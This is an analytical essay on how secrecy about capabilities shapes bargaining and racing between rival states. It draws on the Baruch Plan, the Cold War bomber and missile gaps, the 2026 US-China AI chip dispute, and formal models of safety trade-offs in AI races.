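Secrecy can ruin this bargain in two ways. A leader that overestimates its rival may think the gap is too small to risk sharing anything, and one that underestimates its rival may see no need to make concessions. The trailing state should want the leader to see it as a serious competitor that is unlikely to win. That is hard to convey without revealing something, but it doesn't have to reveal everything, because the bargain works even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

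### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would look for secret work in every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was running. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. Moscow objected to the inspections and to losing its veto, and the plan never took effect.

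Coe and Vaynman's two limits help explain why. A few hidden bombs would have mattered enormously, so the inspectors would have needed to be almost certain of finding them. But inspectors free to search for uranium plants anywhere in the Soviet Union would also have seen its factories, railways and war damage. American bomber crews had poor maps of the country, and the inspectors' reports would have improved them.

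By refusing the plan, Moscow kept its atomic project hidden until it tested a bomb in 1949, earlier than most American officials expected. It also hid how badly the war had weakened the country. But it gave up the American knowledge about peaceful atomic energy that the plan would have released in stages, though its spies had already obtained much of what it needed for a bomb. It also gave up a chance to stop the American arsenal at about ten weapons, before it grew to several hundred by 1950. That chance was probably small, because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the last stage and Stalin wanted his own regardless.

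Soviet secrecy also hid how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets could need as long as 20 years to build one. An American government that expected a long monopoly had little reason to concede much in exchange for limits. If it had known that the Soviets were three years from a test, it might have offered more, or it might have considered attacking. Moscow gave up leverage to gain time, which was probably the right choice because it wanted a bomb more than any agreement. A trailing state that cared more about an agreement would have had better reason to reveal some of its progress.

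### The dispute over chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes how the US government later loosened the rules for one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January 2026 the government began considering export applications case by case.

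China wants to buy better chips on easier terms, and it can argue for this in two ways. It can try to look strong, to show that the controls have failed. If Chinese companies can build good models on Chinese chips, the United States is giving up sales and getting little for it. Or China can try to look constrained, to show that the controls harm both Chinese companies and the American companies that want to supply them. These arguments undermine each other, and either can backfire. If China looks constrained, American officials will conclude that the controls are working and that they should demand a lot in return for easing them, but if it looks strong, they may decide that it is too dangerous a competitor to help at all.

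China's purchases have not shown which impression is right. In September, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported that the licensed chips were still not moving. Nvidia then said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but did not say why or whether the halt was permanent.

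The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed a "paucity of orders" from China to its efforts to develop its own chips. In Reich's terms, turning down H200s could be a handicap that only a country with good alternatives can bear. But Bessent thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Low orders could also mean that Chinese companies were getting American chips by other routes.

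Some restricted Nvidia chips have certainly reached China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates their total power draw at more than 1.5 gigawatts. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, that would be about 1.5 million chips, close to the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025, though the two estimates may not measure the same things.

The apparent source of China's AI strength matters a great deal to Beijing. Good models suggest that the export controls are pointless if they were trained on Chinese chips, but that the controls have holes if they were trained on smuggled or rented American ones. Washington's natural response to holes is to close them, as it did in November with a rule that treats remote access to powerful chips as an export. Chinese companies now need a license to rent large numbers of restricted chips abroad, and existing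 providers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access.

To win the argument that the controls have failed, China needs to show that it can make good chips in large numbers. But if it released figures on its factories, output and defects, the United States would know which machines and materials to restrict next. Withholding the figures is safer for the factories, but it lets American officials choose the explanation they prefer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* reported that members of Trump's cabinet already disagreed over how to respond to advanced American chips reaching China.

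SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may respond to the rule by training at home and running their finished models abroad. If they do, outsiders may know less about their training than before the rule, because a foreign cloud company can see more of a customer's training than satellite images show.

### What Trump and Xi settled in November 2026

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Their governments had already agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the September summit.

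According to Bessent, the main result on AI in Shenzhen was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese version is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more about the security risks of AI and keep AI under human control, but mentions neither military decisions nor an agreement about them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also discussed superintelligence, without specifically defining it.

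Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding was probably easy to accept because it required neither side to reveal anything, but it also gave neither side a way to catch the other cheating. Satellite images cannot show whether an officer considered a strike recommended by software or simply approved it. Because cheating would almost certainly go undetected, the promise will last only as long as both governments would have kept a human involved without it.

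Neither side has announced any agreement on chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that remain. Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, and the Chinese account does not mention chips. The United States had announced its tighter restrictions only three days before the meeting.

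If doubt about China's strength gave Beijing any leverage over chips, that leverage did not produce better terms in Shenzhen. The doubt could still have prevented something worse, since nobody outside the two governments knows what either asked for in private. The leaders left decisions on their planned tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, which runs until January 10, 2027, for a fourth meeting, in Miami in December. In the 2025 trade talks, China's strongest leverage was its control of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and it had used that leverage openly.

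## Soviet bomber and missile secrecy, 1955 to 1972

At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, ten of the Soviet Union's new long-range jet bombers flew past the reviewing stand, turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight more. Spectators thought they had seen 28. Western analysts used that count to project a fleet of 800 by 1960.

The Soviet Union was well behind the United States in long-range weapons, and for about six years it hid the size of the gap by keeping foreigners away from its bases and factories and by claiming strength it did not have. Historians can now compare the secret American estimates with the weapons the Soviet Union actually had, which is rarely possible when a trailing state hides its weakness.

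### The bomber gap

In July 1956 a U-2, an American spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, photographed 30 of the bombers at an airfield near Leningrad. Analysts estimated the fleet's size by multiplying 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases. In November 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgment of the American intelligence agencies, forecast 150 to 250 of the bombers by 1958 and more than 600 by the mid-1960s. The 30 planes photographed were the entire fleet. The Soviet Union built only 93 before it closed the assembly lines in 1963.

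The U-2 seems to have taken longer to expose the bomber gap than the few weeks Gresham claims in a magazine history of the plane, since the high forecast came more than a year after the first flights. The CIA lowered its figures in 1958, when evidence from the factories suggested that production was slowing. The Air Force replied that the bombers might be coming from three factories that no American plane had photographed. Late in 1959 a U-2 flew over one of the three and found no sign of the bombers.

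By then the United States had built most of a bomber force that eventually totaled more than 2,000 B-47s and almost 750 B-52s. The air show cannot explain all of this buildup, because American factories had been producing B-47s for years before 1955, but it gave the Air Force a good argument for building B-52s faster.

### Counting missiles that nobody had found

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. President Eisenhower had asked a panel of outside experts about fallout shelters. In November the panel gave him the Gaither report, which recommended raising military spending by half and speeding up missile programs. The panel had relied on Air Force forecasts that were far too high. Eisenhower kept the report secret and ignored most of it, but its conclusions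 soon leaked to the press.

American intelligence agencies then spent four years estimating how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had or would soon have. The figures in the table come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and estimates that the State Department has since published.

| Estimate made in | For | CIA or agreed figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
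|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 | | |
| August 1958 | 1961 or 1962 | 500 | | |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | | |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| May 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | | |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | |
| **Actual number** | **1961** | **about 4** | | |

The two figures of 500 are more reasonable than they look because they describe how many missiles the Soviet Union could have if it tried, not how many it was expected to have. A footnote to the 1958 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, explains that the analysts picked the number arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet capacity. Few people outside the government could read the footnote, and a measure of capacity is easy to repeat as a forecast.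 The later figures were forecasts, and until the summer of 1961 even the lowest of them for that year was more than ten times too high.

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimating office, wrote in February 1961 that the United States had detected virtually all the successful Soviet launches and could judge the missile's range, accuracy and warhead fairly well. But the evidence about how many missiles the Soviets had built and where they had deployed them was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent said his analysts would have preferred to give no number, but they gave one because the Pentagon needed it for planning.

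The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate of August 1960, shows how American intelligence agencies forecast the size of the Soviet missile force. They calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American bomber bases in one salvo, but the answer depended too heavily on their assumptions to be of much use. They also considered how Soviet factories usually worked and how fast the missile program seemed to be moving. Then they drew up three hypothetical Soviet programs, and each agency chose the one it found most plausible. The Air Force chose the largest because it believed Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to dictate terms to the United States or destroy it.

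Some of this guesswork was reasonable. Khrushchev was cutting the Soviet army, and CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that an informed observer would have expected the cuts to clear the way for an all-out drive to build bombers and missiles. According to an internal CIA history (1975), the estimates of late 1959 gave a realistic date for the first deployments. The analysts were still badly wrong about how much the Soviet Union would build.

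American analysts' worst mistake was to discount their failure to find evidence of missiles. In August 1960 they could not identify any operational launch sites outside the test range, or any troops training to use the missiles. The CIA reasoned that this did not prove there were no missiles. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that throwing it out led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

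A calculation supports the Army. Suppose American planes had photographed a fifth of the places where launch sites were likely, and analysts would have recognized any site in the photographs. The chance of missing every site would have been about 1% if there were 20 scattered at random, and 41% if there were four. Finding nothing should therefore have made a small program look much more likely than a large one. The CIA's best reply would have been that nobody yet knew what a Soviet launch site looked like, so the planes might have photographed one without anyone noticing.

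This is worst-case assessment, which is sensible in moderation. If protecting American bombers from a large missile force costs $5 billion, and failing to protect them when the force exists costs $100 billion, the protection is worth buying whenever the chance that the force exists is above 5%. The Army thought that at the start of 1960 the Soviet Union could launch only a few ICBMs in an emergency, but considered it prudent to plan as if the first units were ready. Worst-case assessment becomes a problem when people mistake the planning assumption for the best guess. By October 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop was telling newspaper readers that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones.

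### What Khrushchev got for his boasts

Khrushchev encouraged these fears. He said that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and in December 1958 Moscow announced that ICBMs were in mass production. He had just given the United States, Britain and France six months to take their troops out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany.

The Western powers stayed in West Berlin, but they agreed to talk about the city. In September 1959 Eisenhower received Khrushchev in the United States, a mark of equal standing that Soviet leaders had long wanted. Khrushchev let the first deadline lapse and set another when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. He wanted a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a "free city", but he never got it.

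East Germany closed the border and built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, which stopped the flight of refugees to the West. This would have succeeded without Khrushchev's claims about missiles he did not have, because the wall stood on East German ground and the Soviet Union had enough conventional troops nearby to take West Berlin within days.

Khrushchev also had many real missiles that could reach Western Europe. The Americans estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles in 1961, and better evidence barely changed this figure. When he threatened London or Paris, he had the missiles to hit them. This makes it hard to tell how much of the West's caution over Berlin came from his false claims about ICBMs. Those claims probably helped him get meetings and attention, but there is little sign that they won him anything more.

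Secrecy's more valuable benefit to the Soviet Union was time. The first Soviet ICBM was huge and took hours to prepare, and its launch pads had no protection against bombing. According to the CIA's later analysis, Soviet leaders decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better design. Secrecy made that decision safer because the United States did not know where the pads were and thought there would soon be hundreds of them, while Moscow paid for only a handful. This would be a large gain if the Americans had otherwise been inclined to attack or threaten an attack, but there is no good evidence that Eisenhower was.

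### Why the United States built a thousand missiles

The timing does not fit very well with the usual charge that Soviet secrecy frightened the United States into building about a thousand Minuteman missiles, which were ready to launch in minutes from underground silos. Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one it favored the United States. That September, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to 10–25, but the Kennedy administration still settled on a thousand Minutemen.

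Carl Kaysen, an economist on the White House staff, argued at the time for a smaller missile force than McNamara wanted. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he recalled that McNamara asked for 1,000 Minutemen and 36 submarines with 16 missiles each. Kaysen and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought five or six hundred Minutemen and half to two-thirds of the submarines would be enough, partly because the United States had learned that Soviet forces were small and could be destroyed with fewer missiles.

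They lost, and Kaysen blamed politics. Kennedy and other Democrats had campaigned in 1960 on the claim that Eisenhower had let the Soviet Union get ahead. The Air Force had not accepted the lower estimates and, as Kaysen remembered it, had asked for as many as ten thousand missiles. McNamara's figure of a thousand was still much larger than Kaysen thought necessary.

Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, gave a similar account in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986). The Air Force first talked of several thousand Minuteman missiles, then came down to 2,000. Gilpatric thought it was acting partly out of rivalry with the Navy, whose missile submarines were moving ahead. The Air Force even lobbied the labor secretary, Arthur Goldberg, who had gone to the missile sites to settle strikes and came back urging Kennedy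 to overrule McNamara.

Eisenhower's record also counts against a simple link between secrecy and spending. He faced the same closed country as Kennedy, with less information, yet he doubted both the bomber gap and the missile gap and rejected most of the Gaither report. However, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA by Bird and Bird, reports that after the Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programs at once.

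American secrecy helped sustain the public's mistaken belief in a missile gap. Eisenhower could have done more to correct it by revealing what the U-2 had found, but he kept quiet to protect the flights, which violated Soviet airspace. He arranged secret briefings for Kennedy in the summer of 1960, but Kennedy kept talking about the gap. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy still believed in it or found it too useful to drop.

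Bird and Bird attribute the missile gap to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of Soviet missile tests. The CIA's own, more defensive history concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis, but puts most of the blame on the shock of Soviet successes in space and on people who publicly compared estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. That explanation is convenient for the CIA, but the public comparisons did matter, because a candidate could not have campaigned on estimates that stayed classified.

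Soviet secrecy probably made the American build-up start earlier and gave it broader political support. It had less to do with the decision to build a thousand Minuteman missiles rather than, say, six hundred. In 1967, President Johnson still blamed ignorance of Soviet forces, telling a private gathering that the United States had been "building things we didn't need to build" before it had satellite photographs.

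### Silence with and without boasting

Secrecy can make a rival look weaker or stronger than it is. Soviet secrecy led American officials to underestimate the Soviet atomic bomb project in the late 1940s and to overestimate Soviet ICBMs ten years later. In both cases they had little evidence, so they relied on their existing opinion of Soviet abilities. That opinion was much higher by the late 1950s because of Sputnik.

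Khrushchev's boasts also pushed American estimates upward. The CIA's history lists his policy statements and his private conversations with American officials among the influences on its analysts. The analysts would probably have guessed too high even without them, since they were also working from successful tests and from calculations of what the Soviet Union might want. The boasts seem to have mattered more to politicians and journalists, who had less evidence and could quote them.

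The Soviet Union also hid its medium-range missiles, and Khrushchev made threats with them, but the American estimate of them was about right. Soviet crews had been test-firing one type about twice a month since 1955, and the Americans also had evidence about production and training. Secrecy distorted the ICBM estimate much more because the ICBM was new and the Americans had little other evidence about its deployment.

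Khrushchev's boasts also made discovery more damaging. Anyone who counted Soviet ICBMs would learn that he had few missiles, that he had lied about them, and that he had thought it necessary to lie.

### What the satellites found

The count came from Corona, a series of American spy satellites that dropped their film in capsules for aircraft to catch in mid-air. The first successful flight, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 flights combined. Settling the argument still took about a year, because some launch sites might have been under cloud or outside the photographed areas, and analysts had to learn what to look for. In mid-1961 the agencies' estimates still ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the State Department.

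The agencies issued their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961), on September 21, 1961. Analysts had noticed that launch sites in the field closely resembled the pads at the Soviet test range, so they knew what to look for. They now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes, three of which they had already suspected. Many other suspected places turned out to have no missiles.

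U.S. intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. The low figure allowed for a token salvo from the test range and perhaps one other complex, while the high figure allowed for a few sites the analysts had not yet found. Even with photographs, the Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers and predicted 250 by mid-1963.

Gilpatric made some of this public on October 21 in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia, and Time printed long excerpts. Kennedy had read the speech in advance, and the State Department had cleared it. Gilpatric later said it was meant both to convince Moscow that the United States was ready to face any threat over Berlin, and to persuade the European allies to spend more on conventional forces. He said in the speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet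 surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He gave no number for Soviet missiles, but said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

Khrushchev dropped his December deadline over Berlin on October 17, four days before the speech, so the speech cannot have forced him to drop it. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) suggests that he had realized the West would not meet the deadline and was worried about war. The new estimate may have made American officials firmer in private during those weeks. The speech was meant to exploit an advantage they already had.

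### Planning a first strike

The new intelligence also made it easier to consider a first strike. On September 5, at the height of the Berlin crisis, Kaysen sent General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a study of how the United States might strike first if it lost a ground battle in Europe. Kaysen objected to the existing war plan, which would have sent up to 3,423 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe at once. The attack would have killed 54% of the Soviet population by the plan's own estimate, and it was so large that the Soviets would see it coming and fire back.

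Kaysen proposed a much smaller attack. He counted 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 airfields they would use on the way to the United States, and at most eight ICBM sites with two aiming points each. That made 88 targets. The 26 airfields could be hit an hour later, which left 62 targets for the first wave. A third of these were close enough to another target for one plane to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Allowing for 25% losses on the way, the United States would send 55, flying low to avoid radar. Kaysen thought the first raid might kill fewer than a million people, and probably not many more than half a million.

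If the Soviet Union had had the 150 ICBMs that the CIA had forecast a year before, 55 bombers could not have done this. Kaysen said in the later interview that the small number of ICBM sites and the time Soviet crews needed to fuel their missiles were important reasons to think the plan made sense at all. Exposure had shown that the force the United States feared was small enough to attack.

The plan still depended on things nobody knew. Kaysen noted that the Soviets might have undiscovered missile sites, bombers moved to other airfields or already in the air, and submarines at sea. If the bombers had an independent 95% chance of destroying each of the 62 first-wave targets, which is better than the 87% average in the existing war plan, they would have about a 4% chance of destroying all of them. Some of those bases might have had nothing ready to launch, but by Kaysen's own figures, a few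 megatons on American cities could kill between 5 and 13 million people.

Kennedy read a summary and asked questions about it. On September 20 he met General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers and missiles. Power did not believe the new estimate and wanted more spy flights. He also recommended that, if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States strike first once it had located the key Soviet targets. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, defended the existing plan in October and, in Burr's reading, tacitly rejected Kaysen's.

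Kaysen insisted in 1986 that he had only wanted to see what such a plan would look like and had never thought carrying it out was a good idea. Some of his White House colleagues had objected that writing a plan was a first step toward using it. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter on Paul Nitze, notes that Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report and was by then at the Pentagon, opposed limited nuclear options for defending West Berlin.

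The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a July 1961 briefing for Kennedy and argued that some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected the United States to have enough missiles for a successful first strike by late 1963. The argument depends on an interpretation of brief notes, and nobody has shown that Kennedy wanted such a strike. American officials could by then plan around Soviet weakness and hint at it in speeches, but it had not made them confident enough to attack.

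### Missiles in Cuba

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, about 90 miles from Florida. Many historians connect this to the collapse of his bluff about Soviet missile strength. He had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but hundreds with shorter ranges. Putting some of those in Cuba would let him threaten American cities without waiting for the next ICBM.

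The American lead in nuclear weapons was large. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts the American arsenal at 203 ICBMs, 144 submarine missiles and 1,306 long-range bombers. He says the United States had about nine times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and that Khrushchev was acutely aware of the imbalance. He also stresses that Kennedy was expanding American forces at a record pace despite this lead.

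But Khrushchev had known all along that he was behind. Gilpatric's speech revealed to him, and everyone else, that the Americans knew it too. If he had been relying on their ignorance to keep them cautious, he now needed real missiles quickly. That explanation fits the timing of his decision to deploy missiles in Cuba, which he made in the spring of 1962, but other explanations fit it too. He also wanted to protect Cuba, which Cuban exiles had invaded with CIA support the year before, and he may have hoped to gain an advantage in another confrontation over Berlin.

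Khrushchev also resented the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* traces their deployment to the Soviet successes of 1957, after which the United States placed missiles in Europe to reassure allies who doubted its protection. The Jupiters could hit the western Soviet Union from Turkey. If this account is right, the United States brought missiles to the Soviet border because the Soviet Union looked strong, and Khrushchev had another reason to respond to them once the United States discovered that it was weaker than it looked.

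In October 1962 a U-2 photographed the Soviet missiles in Cuba before all of them were ready. Khrushchev withdrew them in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He gained more from this than from his boasts about ICBMs, but he had to deploy real missiles and run a serious risk of nuclear war.

### How satellites made the 1972 limits possible

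The Soviet Union then built the missiles it had pretended to have. By October 1, 1972, it had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 launchers on submarines, according to an American paper released through The Black Vault. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers.

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons. One froze the number of launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles for five years, and the other restricted defenses against missiles. Each country would check the other's compliance with its own satellites and other sensors rather than by sending inspectors. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or hide launchers from them.

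Satellites solved much of the problem that had wrecked the Baruch Plan. A missile silo takes many months to dig and is hard to disguise from above, so the chance of catching a violation was high. The Soviet Union gave up little extra secrecy by agreeing to the count, because the Americans were counting anyway.

Satellite photographs showed how many silos each country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The freeze therefore did not limit warheads, and both countries kept adding them.

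The same photographs would have been far more dangerous to the Soviet Union in 1961, when it had a few unprotected launch pads and anyone who knew where they were could plan to bomb them, as Kaysen did. By 1972 it had hundreds of hardened silos, which were much harder to destroy, and missile submarines that satellites could not follow underwater, so it could let the Americans count its launchers with less risk. A Soviet government as weak as Khrushchev's would probably have found even this modest openness hard to accept. That is a problem for the advice that a trailing state should trade its secrecy for a treaty early on.

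Catching up had been expensive. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* argues that the military build-up of these years, in conventional forces as well as missiles, eventually destroyed the Soviet economy. Khrushchev's bluff deserves at most a small share of the blame, because the Soviet Union had wanted more missiles before the United States chose to build a thousand, and its economy had many other problems.

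### When analysts guessed too low

American forecasts of Soviet missile forces were often too low in the 1960s, so secrecy did not reliably lead to worst-case assessment. Satellites now gave the CIA an accurate count of the missiles already in place and a good view of those under construction, but they could not show how many more the Soviet leaders meant to build. According to the CIA's own history of the period, the agency underestimated how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match or overtake American missile forces.

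In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, compared a decade of American forecasts with what the Soviet Union later deployed and found that the forecasts had mostly been too low. He used this finding to attack the idea that the United States raced because it exaggerated Soviet strength. Analysts embarrassed by the missile gap may have become reluctant to predict a large Soviet build-up, even when one was under way. Wohlstetter was right about the 1960s, but the estimates of the late 1950s had still been too high, and his comparison does not show that American planners ignored the worst case when they bought weapons.

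In 1976 the CIA gave its secret evidence to a group of outside experts who shared Wohlstetter's criticism of the agency, and asked them for a rival assessment. The group, known as Team B, included Nitze. It concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions and that Moscow was seeking superiority over the United States.

Team B went too far the other way. It suggested, for example, that the Soviet Union might already be using a system to track submarines without listening for them, although there was no evidence that such a system existed. Very similar reasoning had led to the belief in 1960 that the Soviet Union had many ICBMs that no one had detected. Team B also expected the Soviet air force to buy far more of its new Backfire bombers than it did.

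A 1979 review found that the CIA's regular estimates of the 1970s predicted some new Soviet missiles and air defenses fairly well, but exaggerated how thoroughly the Soviet Union would rebuild its missile sites and underestimated how fast its missiles would become more accurate. A trailing state that hides its forces can expect its rival to misjudge them badly, but it has little control over whether the rival's estimates will be too high or too low. American estimates were too high when the Soviet Union was weak and too low when it was catching up, partly because analysts were trying not to repeat their previous mistake.

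## Whether a leader races harder when it cannot see its rival

In 1960 American officials knew they could not count Soviet missiles, but they still had to decide how many to build. A government that leads in AI faces a similar problem, and in its case hurrying may also cause an accident. Several formal models of technology races compare how careful a leader is when it knows its rival's strength and when it has to guess.

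### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the simplest version, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x − s*, and the team with the best performance wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

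A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *η*, where *η* is the *enmity* between the teams. At *η* = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at *η* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply this to two states and add luck. If the states' performances are *k₁* and *k₂*, the first state wins with probability

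1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m*(*k₁* − *k₂*))).

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. If *m* is infinite, the better performer always wins, as in the older model. Decisiveness is probably low while nobody knows which approach will work, and high once states are improving a design they understand.

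There are three information conditions to compare. Each state knows its own capability and its rival's if capabilities are public, but only its own if they are private. In the third condition, no state knows even its own capability, because states cannot tell whether their money and researchers will produce results.

Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. With *η* at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the safer of the two changes at an *m* of about 6. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than private knowledge, because a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to gamble.

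When states know each other's capabilities, those far apart can relax, while close rivals cut corners to a degree that depends on decisiveness. For two equally capable states, the payoffs imply a safety level of 2/(*mη*), up to a maximum of 1. With *η* at 0.9, both are completely safe until *m* reaches about 2.2, but their safety falls to 0.37 at an *m* of 6 and 0.11 at 20. States that cannot see each other react less sharply to decisiveness because they expect a fairly wide gap in capability, so they don't expect a little corner-cutting to change who wins.

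### Distant laggards and close ones

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.2, enmity is 0.9 and the better performer always wins. If capabilities are public, the leader can work out how far its rival would go. The trailing state could win by taking fewer precautions, but its payoff would then be only its own low safety level. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *η*) times the leader's safety level. It will therefore not go below that level, and the leader needs to be just fast enough to beat it there. Writing *y* for the trailing state's capability, this means

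*x − s* = *y* − (1 − *η*)*s*, so *s* = (*x − y*)/*η*, up to a maximum of 1.

Against a rival at 0.3, the leader chooses (1.2 − 0.3)/0.9 = 1.0 and takes no risk. Against a rival at 1.1, it chooses 0.1/0.9 = 0.11.

If capabilities are private, the leader has to choose one safety level for every rival it might face. Less care makes it a little more likely to win, but also makes its AI more dangerous if it would have won anyway. The level that balances the two is

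*s*(*x*) = ∫₀ˣ *F*(*c*)^*η* d*c* / *F*(*x*)^*η*,

where *F*(*c*) is the chance that the rival's capability is below *c*. If every capability up to *μ* is equally likely, *F*(*c*) is *c*/*μ*. The *μ* cancels out and the formula becomes *x*/(1 + *η*). The leader therefore chooses 1.2/1.9 = 0.63 whichever rival it actually has.

| Trailing state's capability | Leader's safety, public | Leader's safety, private | Trailing state's payoff, public | Trailing state's payoff, private |
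|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.100 | 0.063 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.011 | 0.063 |

Secrecy raises the risk of disaster from zero to 37% if the trailing state is far behind, and lowers it from 89% to 37% if it is close. It starts to lower the risk when the trailing state's capability passes 0.63, about half the leader's. This threshold is higher in a less hostile race: if enmity were 0.5, any state with less than two-thirds of the leader's capability would do better if the leader could see it.

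A leader that overestimates a weak state may offer it better terms but also take more risks with its own AI.

Even in a perfectly decisive race, keeping capabilities private can raise, lower or barely change the average risk across all possible pairs of rivals, depending on *μ* and *η*. With *η* at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private. If *μ* is 3, so that capability matters much more than corner-cutting, the risk is 27% with public knowledge and 13% with private. If *μ* and *η* are both 0.5, the risk is 67% with public knowledge and 78% with private.

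### What the models leave out

States in these models cannot choose whether to reveal their capabilities. If they could, the weakest would have the most to gain from revealing them, and the leader would suspect that a rival that revealed nothing was close behind. Disclosure would then unravel, with states revealing their capabilities one after another, starting with the weakest instead of the strongest.

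Proving weakness is harder than proving strength, though. A state can't prove it is behind by letting outsiders test a poor AI model, because it may have a better one in reserve. To convince the leader, it might have to open its laboratories and data centers.

Both states are also equally well informed in these models. In practice, one may be much easier to observe than the other, and the leader may not have a sensible idea of the range its rival falls in. Secrecy would do much more harm if the leader assumed the worst. A leader that planned for a rival at 1.1 whenever it was unsure would choose a safety level of 0.11, even if the rival was actually at 0.3.

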